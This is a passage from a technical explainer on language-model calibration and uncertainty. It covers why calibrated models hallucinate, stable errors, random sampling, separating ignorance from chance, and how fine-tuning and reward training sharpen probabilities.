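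The underconfidence after written reasoning arises because the frequency of a model's most common answer is treated as the probability that this answer is correct. Suppose that on each problem 60% of the model's attempts reach the correct answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then correct on nearly every problem, so 60% is too low as a measure of confidence in it. But 60% is an accurate estimate of the chance that a single attempt is correct.

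Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether calibration requires foresight. For each of five Qwen base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, straight from a GSM8K question, the distribution of answers the model would eventually give. Models whose distributions were easy to predict had low calibration errors. This check can be done without knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could predict calibration on questions that nobody has solved. However, the evidence is modest. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and style, and most of those with poor foresight used written reasoning, so the pattern may largely reflect that one difference.

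Under the theory, a calibrated base model is also calibrated to the answers that the text would contain. For trivia, these are mostly the true answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect an exception for TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, because its questions, unlike the training text, have correct answers that people seldom give. The model's confidence that an answer will appear in the text can be treated as confidence that the answer is true only where the people who write the text are usually right.

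### Why a calibrated model must make mistakes

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. A base model can serve as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

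[rate of false statements] ≥ 2 × [rate of misjudged statements] − T/F − δ

where T is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

For a birthday that a model has learned nothing about, T is 1 and F is 364, ignoring leap years. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so it rejects them all. It therefore misjudges all the true statements, which make up half of the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. By the bound, at least 99.7% of the birthdays it writes will be false. The actual share is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

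The term δ is usually small after base training for the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by some factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues check this at only one threshold, a much weaker requirement than calibration at every level of confidence.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many facts a model hasn't learned with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of future birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A calibrated base model should then be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The exact bound subtracts small corrections. With a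 billion training examples and no miscalibration (δ = 0), the minimum error rate is 18.9%, with a probability of at least 99%.

The result covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. According to *Innovation* (2026), which extends this work, the earlier form of the result was that the error rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the total probability of facts absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no such statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as the details of books and articles, so invented references need another explanation.

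Some errors come from the limits of a particular model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Other errors come from mistakes in the training text. The theorems exclude this source by assuming that everything in the text is true.

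The theorems also do not make errors inevitable for every system. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the theorems to base models.

The mistakes a model must make to be calibrated also come with low confidence. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 will rarely give the same birthday twice, as DeepSeek-V3's three answers suggest. Software that asked the same question many times and withheld any answer the model rarely gave would catch most of these guesses.

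### Mistakes that every sample repeats

That safeguard fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this problem undermines most current methods for measuring a model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how consistent a model's answers are without checking them against the facts, so an answer the model gives every time gets the same score whether it is right or wrong.

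Suppose all the sampled answers agree on 600 out of 1,000 questions, and the agreed answer is wrong for 30 of them. No cut-off based on agreement could flag the 30 wrong answers without also flagging the 570 right ones.

One reply is that a measure of uncertainty should reflect what a model believes, so high confidence in a false belief is accurate. Chen and colleagues accept this for research but say that a user needs to know which answers are wrong. Another reply is that agreement predicts correctness well enough on standard tests. Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate those scores and the most important errors go undetected.

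They also found that different methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. On one set of science questions, they compared the 10% that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the 10% chosen by another method, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. The overlap they report means that the two lists shared about 15% of their questions, compared with 10% for two random lists. So at least one of the methods must be a poor guide to what the other measures, though the overlap doesn't show which.

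The objection is right that agreement alone can't establish truth, but agreement can still be evidence of it. The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues help show how strong that evidence is, because they compared answer frequencies with correct answers. In the example above, the model is 100% confident on 600 questions and right on 95% of them, a calibration error of 5 percentage points. If stable errors were common in base models that answer directly, those models would have looked overconfident, but almost none did.

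When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 95%, about one in 20 is still wrong, and calibration doesn't identify which one. The experiments also offer less reassurance about post-trained models, which were often overconfident, and none about popular misconceptions. Chen and colleagues don't measure what share of errors are stable, so the size of the problem for current assistants is unclear.

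Answer frequencies also depend on the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues point out that a temperature near zero makes all the answers agree, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. An answer's frequency can be used as confidence only if someone has checked it against correct answers for the same model, at the same settings and on similar questions.

### Whether token probabilities match known odds

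The correct probabilities for coins and dice are known in advance, so a model's output is easier to check. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as flipping a coin or picking a playing card. Every answer was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from even. When the request specified a fair coin, both models gave "heads" a probability above 99%. For a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 92%, instead of the correct 17%.

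Both models could give the correct odds in conversation, so a token probability of 99% for "heads" is not the model's estimate of how often a coin lands heads.

The study drew only five samples per request, and some of its DeepSeek results are hard to interpret. When the die was not described as fair, DeepSeek answered "4" all five times, although the average token probability was 0.3. Five independent draws would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

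Whether these probabilities are wrong depends on the task. Wagner and Abend point out that assigning 100% to "heads" is ideal for a single guess about a coin that favors heads. But someone who asks for a simulated toss wants a random result, so a model that always answers "heads" fails, even though each answer looks fine by itself.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested language models on text that states the odds. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%, when the correct figure is just over 50%. The researchers had instructed the post-trained models to match the numbers, so favoring the best guess does little to justify this result, and it doesn't justify the effects of word order at all. Regardless of the numbers, GPT-4o mini often chose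 whichever color came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the second.

A different problem with base models is that their probabilities can fail to reflect odds stated in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the token probabilities of small open models after 50 phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the models favored heads, which could partly reflect how people write about coins. But when the prompt first said how often the coin lands on heads, the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. This is hard to defend even as a prediction of text, because an author who describes a coin that rarely lands on heads should be more likely to report tails.

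Examples worked better than descriptions. Adding three earlier tosses to the prompt brought the probabilities much closer to the coin's odds, though even 100 tosses left a gap. To see how the models learned from examples, Gupta and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian learner that keeps running totals of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new toss. The learner counts all tosses equally when γ is 1 and gives older tosses less weight when γ is smaller.

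The base version of Llama 3.1 8B behaved most like a learner with γ at 0.88, which remembers about eight tosses, and the post-trained version like one with γ at 0.47, which remembers about two. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the estimates of a learner that remembers only eight tosses would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, however many tosses it saw. That could explain part of the gap that remained after 100 examples. Some forgetting was appropriate in this test, though, because the coin's chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through.

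Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for random draws from 15 distributions. When each of 1,000 draws came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution, and the other passed it for one.

That test is strict. A model that simulates a 70% event would usually fail if its frequency were off by more than about 4 percentage points. But most of the misses were much larger. For an event with a probability of 70%, eight of the 11 models missed by about 30 points, as a model would if it gave its best guess, the likelier outcome, every time.

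Results improved somewhat when a model wrote all 1,000 draws in a single response. The best model passed 40% of the tests and the median model passed 7%. Earlier draws are then in the model's context, so it can compensate for an excess of one outcome. This can bring the overall frequencies closer to the target, but the draws are no longer independent.

The bias can also depend on details unrelated to the odds, such as the language used. When asked for random whole numbers from −10 to 10 in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (a 2026 benchmark), the model Kimi K2.5 chose fairly evenly in English but kept choosing the same number in Chinese.

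Models can do better when they don't rely on the randomness of their own token choices. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models produce reasonably random numbers when they use a software tool or work through a random-number algorithm in writing. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompting method that replaces the tool with several stages of arithmetic. The method came closest to the target distribution in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. In these cases, a calculation makes the answer frequencies match the odds, and the token probability of the final number mostly reflects how reliably the model copies the result.

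### Whether a model should match what people say

Opinions, unlike coin flips, raise the question of whether matching the real frequencies suits a model's purpose. If 2% of adults in a survey say that the Earth is flat, an assistant that matched this share would tell one user in 50 that the Earth is flat.

There is a good case for matching when the task is to imitate a population. A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey responses needs minority answers in the right proportions, because a model that always gave the majority view would make the public look unanimous. Training pushes a base model toward matching, since it predicts many people's answers best when its probabilities reflect how often people give each answer.

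Lovering and colleagues suggest another reason, which applies to recommendations. If a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model names the same one to everybody, each user gets a reasonable answer, but the other restaurants lose customers for no good reason. This argument supports variety among equally good answers, but not giving worse answers because some people believe them.

For questions of fact, the popularity of an answer matters only as evidence, and a model may have much better evidence. Matching a population's answers also requires someone to choose the population. The share of people giving each answer would differ among adults in one country, everyone in the world and the people who write web pages, and a user who asks a general question hasn't chosen among these groups. Finally, a user who receives one randomly drawn opinion can't tell whether it is common or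 rare.

Stating what share of people hold each view avoids this last problem. A model that answers "About 2% of adults say the Earth is flat" reports what people think without presenting a false claim as the answer. Models also seem better at this than at varying their answers to match the shares. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which found that models could describe how opinions vary within a group but could not reproduce that variation in their own answers.

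Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure with census figures. They asked six models to write 1,000 descriptions each of a person wearing a coat, and the prompt included the US population shares to match. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male, against a target of 49.5%, and described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%. Llama 4 Scout made 97% of the people female. Because the prompt gave the correct shares, a lack of population data can't explain the errors. So if a post-trained model gives the same opinion in 97% of samples, that is poor evidence that 97% of people hold it.

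## Telling the sources of uncertainty apart

If a model answers "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%, the split could come from ignorance, chance, an unclear question or differences between the people whose text it learned from. The percentages alone cannot show which, so finding the cause takes more information, such as a second answer to the same question or a change to the prompt.

### Why the output alone doesn't reveal the cause

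Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved this for the division between ignorance and chance. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the distribution of true answers, p*, and the model's distribution over meaning classes, p. As in Bakman and colleagues' formula for tokens, this is the sum of the entropy H(p*), which measures the variety among true answers, and the divergence KL(p*, p), which measures the model's ignorance. This definition treats all variety among true answers as chance. For example, several drugs are correct answers to "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", so even a perfect model would be somewhat uncertain.

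The proof has three steps, which work for any output p over K possible answers:

1. Suppose that the true answers have exactly the distribution p. The divergence is then zero, so all the uncertainty is chance.
2. Suppose instead that only one answer is true, and that it is the one the model considers least likely. The lowest of K probabilities is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log₂ K bits. All the uncertainty is now ignorance.
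3. The output is p in both cases. Any score that depends only on the output is therefore the same in both, although the ignorance differs.

For the 60/40 split, ignorance is zero if the true answers also split 60/40, and 1.32 bits if "tails" is the only true answer.

The result doesn't apply to methods that also use the question. Anyone who reads "What is the capital of France?" knows that it has one true answer, whatever probabilities a model gives.

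### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Most tests of uncertainty methods use questions with a single correct answer. For these questions, H(p*) is zero, and the model's ignorance is −log₂ of the probability it gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues show that entropy has to be informative in this case.

When entropy is high, no answer can have a very high probability, including the correct one. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.97 bits, neither has a probability above 60%, so the model's ignorance is at least 0.74 bits.

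Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because a model can be confident and wrong, but a low average loss limits how often this happens. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 bits, and on four-fifths of the questions it assigns some answer a probability of at least 95%. Each time that answer is wrong, the loss is at least 4.32 bits, so such errors can occur on at most 4.6% of all questions, or 5.8% of the confident ones. This limit is of little use when the average loss is high, as it is for a model that often repeats the same wrong answer.

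A similar argument applies to ensembles, which are groups of models that answer the same question. Researchers calculate the disagreement between models like the disagreement between readings of a question. It can't be larger than the entropy of the models' average prediction. If the question has only one true answer, strong disagreement implies that the average prediction is far from it.

The argument fails when there are several true answers. Suppose three models always answer "heads" and two always answer "tails". Their disagreement is 0.97 bits, but if the true answers are 60% heads and 40% tails, the average of the five models is exactly right. Each model is badly wrong by itself, so the disagreement indicates ignorance in the individual models, but it doesn't measure the error of their average, which is the ensemble's prediction.

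### Tests on questions with several right answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known distributions of true answers. They took 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several correct answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. To get the distributions, they counted the English Wikipedia passages that connect each answer with the question's keywords, using a language model to check that the passages state the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, a distribution of 67/33.

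They compared several methods on three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each method's score is the probability that, given two questions, it assigns more uncertainty to the one with the larger divergence. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Small network trained on the model's activations | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
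| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The methods did better on AmbigQA partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. Their scores fell as the true answers became more varied. Among the questions with the most varied answers, many methods tended to rate the model as more ignorant where it was less ignorant.

On MAQA, the problem was worse for larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, the score of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 with 27 billion, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often hasn't learned the answers and spreads its probability widely, so its entropy still indicates a lack of knowledge. A larger model's entropy, they think, more often reflects the real variety of correct answers.

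These scores depend on treating frequencies in Wikipedia as the true distribution, but those frequencies are themselves probabilities of text. Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often as Anna, though both are correct answers. A model that always answers "Elsa" makes no mistakes, yet its measured ignorance would be about 1.3 bits, because the study assigns 1% probability to any correct answer the model never produced. The counts can also be small. The three components of the "fire triangle" (heat, fuel and oxygen) have counts of 31, 32 and 25 passages, which are consistent with equal shares.

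Tomov and colleagues obtained similar distributions from two other collections of text. When they allowed for errors in the counts, the scores fell further. But these checks only compare text frequencies with one another. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach such frequencies with unlimited data. The near-random scores depend on the Wikipedia estimates, although the proof doesn't.

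An earlier study that avoids this difficulty had milder results. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), who introduced the dataset in *MAQA*, asked models to list every answer and tested whether uncertainty predicted which listed answers were wrong. This test requires a list of correct answers but not their frequencies. When questions had several correct answers instead of one, the AUROC of entropy fell from 69% to 61% for Qwen1.5 7B and from 66% to 61% for Mistral 7B, so entropy was still somewhat useful for finding wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the single-answer questions came from different datasets and may have differed in difficulty.

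### One 60/40 split with four causes

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey from 2019, has a neat pair of examples. The survey contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A model could give a 60/40 split for either, and for two more questions with the same possible answers:

| Question | Cause of the split | How often two separate answers agree | What would settle it |
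|---|---|---|---|
| Does "kichwa" mean head or tail? | Ignorance | 100% | Supplying the meaning |
| How does this bent coin land? | Chance | 52% | Nothing known before the toss |
| Two coins landed differently. How did "the coin" land? | Reading | 52% | Saying which coin |
| Is heads or tails the luckier call? | Author | 52% | Naming a person whose view is known |

The third column describes two true answers from independent sources. Two Swahili speakers will give the same meaning, so a model that doesn't know the word should assign 60% to both answers being "head", 40% to both being "tail", and 0% to the answers differing. Two tosses of the bent coin are independent, so the probabilities are 36% for two heads, 16% for two tails, and 24% for each mixed order. The two tosses match 52% of the time.

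Two people also agree 52% of the time if each independently chooses which coin the question is about, or if they are drawn at random from a population that splits 60/40 over luck. A second answer therefore distinguishes ignorance of a single fact from the other three causes, but doesn't distinguish those three from each other.

Changing the prompt can help tell these sources apart. If the model was unsure which reading was intended, specifying "the coin on the left" should move its probability to 100%. Attributing the answer to someone who always calls tails should do the same if the model was unsure about the author. Neither change should affect the probabilities for the bent coin, which should stay at 60/40 even if the prompt gives the coin's exact odds. Hou and colleagues' clarification method systematically fixes the reading and compares the answers under different readings.

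The order of these changes matters because one sentence can affect several sources of uncertainty. Adding "kichwa means head" would help a model that hasn't learned Swahili. It would also affect a model that has learned the word but gives high probability to a careless author, since the sentence is evidence of a careful one. It therefore makes sense to specify the question and name a careful Swahili speaker before supplying the meaning. Even then, a real model's response to the prompt may not follow the mixture formula.

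The results also depend on what the two answers have in common, because the test counts anything unknown that they share as ignorance and anything that varies independently between them as chance. If the same person answers the question about luck twice, the answers will agree, and the test will classify uncertainty about who wrote them as ignorance. Herbold and Lemmerich ask researchers to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary.

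The people answering must also know the truth. If they were guessing about "kichwa", they would often disagree, and the test would classify the uncertainty as chance. If they all shared a misconception, they would agree on the wrong meaning.

### Training a model on pairs of answers

The idea of testing joint predictions predates its use in language models. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two forecasters who both give a coin a two-thirds chance of landing heads on the next toss. One is certain of those odds, and the other thinks the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. The first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1 in 243, and the second gives it 1 in 3.

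*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns such comparisons into a training method. Each training example contains a question and two independent answers from the same source. The model learns to predict both answers with the usual cross-entropy loss, and it is given the first answer when it predicts the second. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student copying from a neighbor, which wouldn't help an expert. If the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the model's prediction without it didn't match the true distribution.

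The size of the improvement measures the ignorance:

variance of the true probability of y = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and p(y again | y) is the probability it gives to y as the second answer when the first answer was y. For the Swahili word, the variance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. For the bent coin with known odds, it is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.

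The formula also works for mixtures of ignorance and chance. The earlier coin lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time. After one head, the probability of another rises from 70% to 75.7%. The variance is 0.7 × (0.757 − 0.7) = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, which is exactly how far 50% and 90% are from 70%.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, this variance is correct on average over the questions the model can't tell apart. They don't have to assume anything about the source except that its two answers are independent. They also prove a limit on false answers:

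[share of answers the source would never give] ≤ 1 − average of p(y) / p(y again | y)

For "head" as the meaning of "kichwa", the ratio is 0.6/1, so the limit is 40%, which is also the actual probability that "head" is wrong.

One experiment used photographs that had each been labeled by more than 50 people. The networks predicted what share of people would choose each label. The better of the two pair-trained networks had an average squared error of 0.052, which it estimated as 0.054. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks had a similar error, 0.053, but the estimate based on disagreement among its members was only 0.014. The researchers then made the task harder by adding labels and scrambling the center of each image. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148, while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network's error rose to 0.150, and its estimate rose to 0.153.

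A test with language used a small transformer trained to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The method has to separate the model's uncertainty about the digit from the uncertainty that comes from having many ways to describe it. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the probability of the string "That's an even number" was 2.5%. It rose to 4.8% after the model was shown that answer once. The ratio of the first probability to the second was 0.53, close to the chance that a random digit is even. For a statement that spelled out "seven" letter by letter, the ratio was 0.09, close to the one-in-ten chance that a random digit is seven.

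The share of false statements was usually slightly below the theoretical limit. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. A few were above 10,000, usually when the first answer was garbled. Johnson and colleagues recommend distrusting answers with ratios far from 1 in either direction.

They also trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake on a grid. The experts always knew which part of the ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair had the same unsafe patch, so the patch's location counted as something the model didn't know. When the patch was hidden, filtering by the ratio removed the routes across the ice and kept the safe ones around it.

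The main obstacle is the data. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the method to predicting numbers, proves that training examples with only one answer can't separate ignorance from chance, however a developer tries to turn that answer into a pair. If the developer used each answer twice, the copies would always agree, so even coin tosses would look like facts the model hadn't learned. Copied web pages would have the same effect. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, but their language experiment used a small model and artificial text.

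Some questions can't have a second independent answer. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a patient's health outcome, which happens only once. Two doctors can still give independent opinions of the same X-ray, but their agreement measures how doctors judge the scan, which may differ from what happens to the patient.

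Their paper extends the method from two answers to k, because pairs reveal only the average and variance of the true probabilities. Suppose a second coin lands heads 30% of the time with probability 0.2 and 80% of the time with probability 0.8. Like the coin above, it has an average of 70% and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of tosses can't distinguish the two. But chance accounts for 0.73 bits of uncertainty for the first coin and 0.75 for the second. Groups of three tosses would distinguish them, since the probability of three heads is 42.7% for the first and 41.5% for the second.

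With k answers per question, the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the data that one version of the method needs grows in proportion to the number of possible answers raised to the power k. With ten possible answers, going from two answers per question to five multiplies the data needed by 1,000.

A model's estimate of its own ignorance also needs checking. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that predictions with the same average can have different estimated variances, and that ordinary calibration can hide errors in each group. Suppose a model gives 60% on two equal-sized sets of questions, but its estimated ignorance is low for the first and high for the second. If it is right on 70% of the first set and 50% of the second, it looks calibrated overall. The paper's stricter condition requires it to be right 60% of the time on each set.

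### Showing a model an earlier answer

Repeated prompting is meant to get similar information from an existing model without further training. Yadkori and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for questions that can have several correct answers. The model answers a question, the software adds that answer to the prompt, and the model answers again. If the model's probabilities match the distribution of true answers, adding one of those answers to the prompt shouldn't change the probabilities of its next answer. Otherwise, the model may switch to the answer in the prompt.

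The method builds a joint distribution from the two steps:

q(y1, y2) = p(y1 | question) × p(y2 | question, y1 shown in the prompt)

It then computes the mutual information between the two answers. This is 0.97 bits for a model that hasn't learned "kichwa" and always repeats the answer in the prompt, and zero for a model that keeps its 60/40 split for the bent coin.

Pair training gives a model a reason to treat the first answer as evidence from a reliable source, but repeated prompting relies on the model already doing so. A model might know that "kichwa" means "head" but repeat "tail" because the prompt says it, which the method would count as ignorance. An ignorant model that sticks to its first guess would appear to know the answer. A model asked to name a *Frozen* princess might know both names but say "Anna" after seeing "Elsa" to avoid repeating itself, so its second answer would depend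 on the first.

Tomov and colleagues object that studies of how models handle conflicting information contradict the method's assumptions. In tests on their datasets, the method scored 0.80 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA and 0.60 to 0.66 on AmbigQA, about the same as semantic entropy. This is disappointing for a method designed for questions with several answers, although the reference distributions again came from Wikipedia counts. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes the method more favorably, as a useful way to identify high ignorance when there are several good responses.

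Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied a similar method for single tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. A model unsure how to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact, while "Vänern is" has many natural continuations. They completed a copy of the prompt with one of the model's candidate tokens and put it before the original prompt. They expected the model to be more likely to repeat that token when it lacked the fact.

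They first showed that a network can learn this behavior. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions whose first digit indicated whether the answer was fixed or random each time. The trained model adopted the answer shown in the prompt, even if it was wrong, when the question had a fixed answer, but ignored the one shown when answers were random.

Real text has no such label, so the researchers used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. If the small model was uncertain about a token but the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. For LLaMA models, the copying test separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of 61% to 71%. The small model's entropy scored 52% to 56%, but the researchers had selected tokens with similar entropy, which made entropy a weak baseline. The copying test failed on the Pythia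 models, where it scored 53% to 54%.

The result also depended on formatting. In one comparison, the AUROC was 68% with a marker for the start of a new document between the two copies of the prompt, and 56% without one. The researchers suggest that the marker makes the candidate look like information from another document. Without it, the model may treat the repetition as part of the same text, which would make the change in its prediction weaker evidence of what it knows.

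Classifiers trained on the small model's activations did much better than copying. Their AUROC for predicting whether the large model would be nearly certain was 93% to 94% on Wikipedia articles, and 79% to 88% on computer code, parliamentary debates and question-and-answer forums. These tests left out intermediate cases, and including them lowered the accuracy to about 75% for one pair of models.

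Tomov and colleagues' classifiers scored much lower on questions with several answers, but their task was harder. The wording "is the largest lake in" alone shows that only one name can follow, and a network can use this information even if it can't supply the name. Estimating its divergence from the true distribution of several answers also requires some indication of how wrong its own probabilities are. The large model is also an imperfect substitute for the truth. If both models are uncertain because they lack an obscure fact, this method attributes their uncertainty to chance.

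## What fine-tuning on answers and rewards does to the probabilities

When a base model assigns an answer a probability of 60%, it estimates how often that answer would follow the prompt in a large body of text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model in two stages, first on example answers and then on rewards. The first stage keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the text that the model learns to predict. The second stage replaces the loss, and it can raise that 60% to 92% without making the model's most probable answer correct more often.

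### Training on approved answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on prompts paired with responses that developers select to be helpful (Wagner and Abend). The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each response follows a given prompt in these examples.

Fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities without teaching it any geography. In the earlier example about the capital of Georgia, a base model gave 54% to Tbilisi, 36% to Atlanta and 10% to the joke answer "G". People who write approved answers rarely joke, so fine-tuning would move the probabilities to about 60% for Tbilisi and 40% for Atlanta. If the developer instructs the writers to assume that "Georgia" means the country, Tbilisi would get 100%.

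For questions of fact, the effect depends on what the writers of the example answers know. If they look up each scientist's birthday, a model with a 70% credence in March still minimizes its expected loss by giving March a probability of 70%, as in base training. But if the writers know no more than the model and always give their best guess, they will answer March every time, and the model minimizes its loss by giving March 100%. Training on guesses can therefore make a model overconfident even when the loss is proper.

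The evidence on whether training on example answers harms calibration is mixed. In the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, the version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) and found overconfidence whichever dataset the developers had used. One possible reason is that these datasets are small and developers often train on them several times. The model can then memorize the approved answers and lower its training loss by giving them nearly 100% probability, even where it could not have predicted them.

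Label smoothing, the remedy in the paper's title, takes a small share of the target probability from the approved answer and spreads it evenly over all the options. With two options and a share of 10%, the target for the approved answer is 95% instead of 100%. Smoothing reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy. The smoothed loss isn't proper, since the best report for a true 60/40 split is 59/41. But this small bias toward doubt counteracts a larger one toward confidence.

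### Training on rewards

A reward is a score for one response. It may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts human ratings. Because a high average reward alone favors giving the best-scoring response 100%, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model p0:

J(p) = [sum of p(y) × r(y)] − β × [sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p0(y))]

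Both sums run over every possible response y. The number r(y) is the expected reward for y, the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't increase J. This means that the derivative of J with respect to p(y), which is r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p0(y)) − β, must be the same for every response. Solving for p(y) gives

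p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / [sum of p0(u) × exp(r(u)/β) over all responses u]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation in full. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

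Suppose a model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers and is calibrated. On any single question one answer earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. Over all the questions that look alike to the model, though, its preferred answer is right 60% of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The formula multiplies the odds of 60/40 by exp(0.2/β):

| β | Probability of the preferred answer | How often a random sample is right | How often the preferred answer is right |
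|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 58% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 60% | 60% |

At a β of 0.05, the model is 99% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. As intended, training has raised the accuracy of a random sample from 52% to 60%, but it has also raised the cross-entropy loss from 0.97 to 2.56 bits.

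In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, base training corrects a model's confidence through adjustments of this mathematical form. Reward training with a β of 0.1 makes an adjustment of the same form that multiplies the odds of the top answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, and raises the loss.

Human preferences can produce the same effect. Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the odds are 1.5, and the formula multiplies A's starting odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. A model that starts at 50/50 would end at 60/40 with a β of 1, which matches the raters, and at 98/2 with a β of 0.1.

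Penalizing wrong answers doesn't prevent the concentration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, abstaining would be better whenever the best guess was less than 50% likely to be right. The model would then score highest by always abstaining on those questions and always giving its best guess on the others.

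### Why equally good answers disappear too

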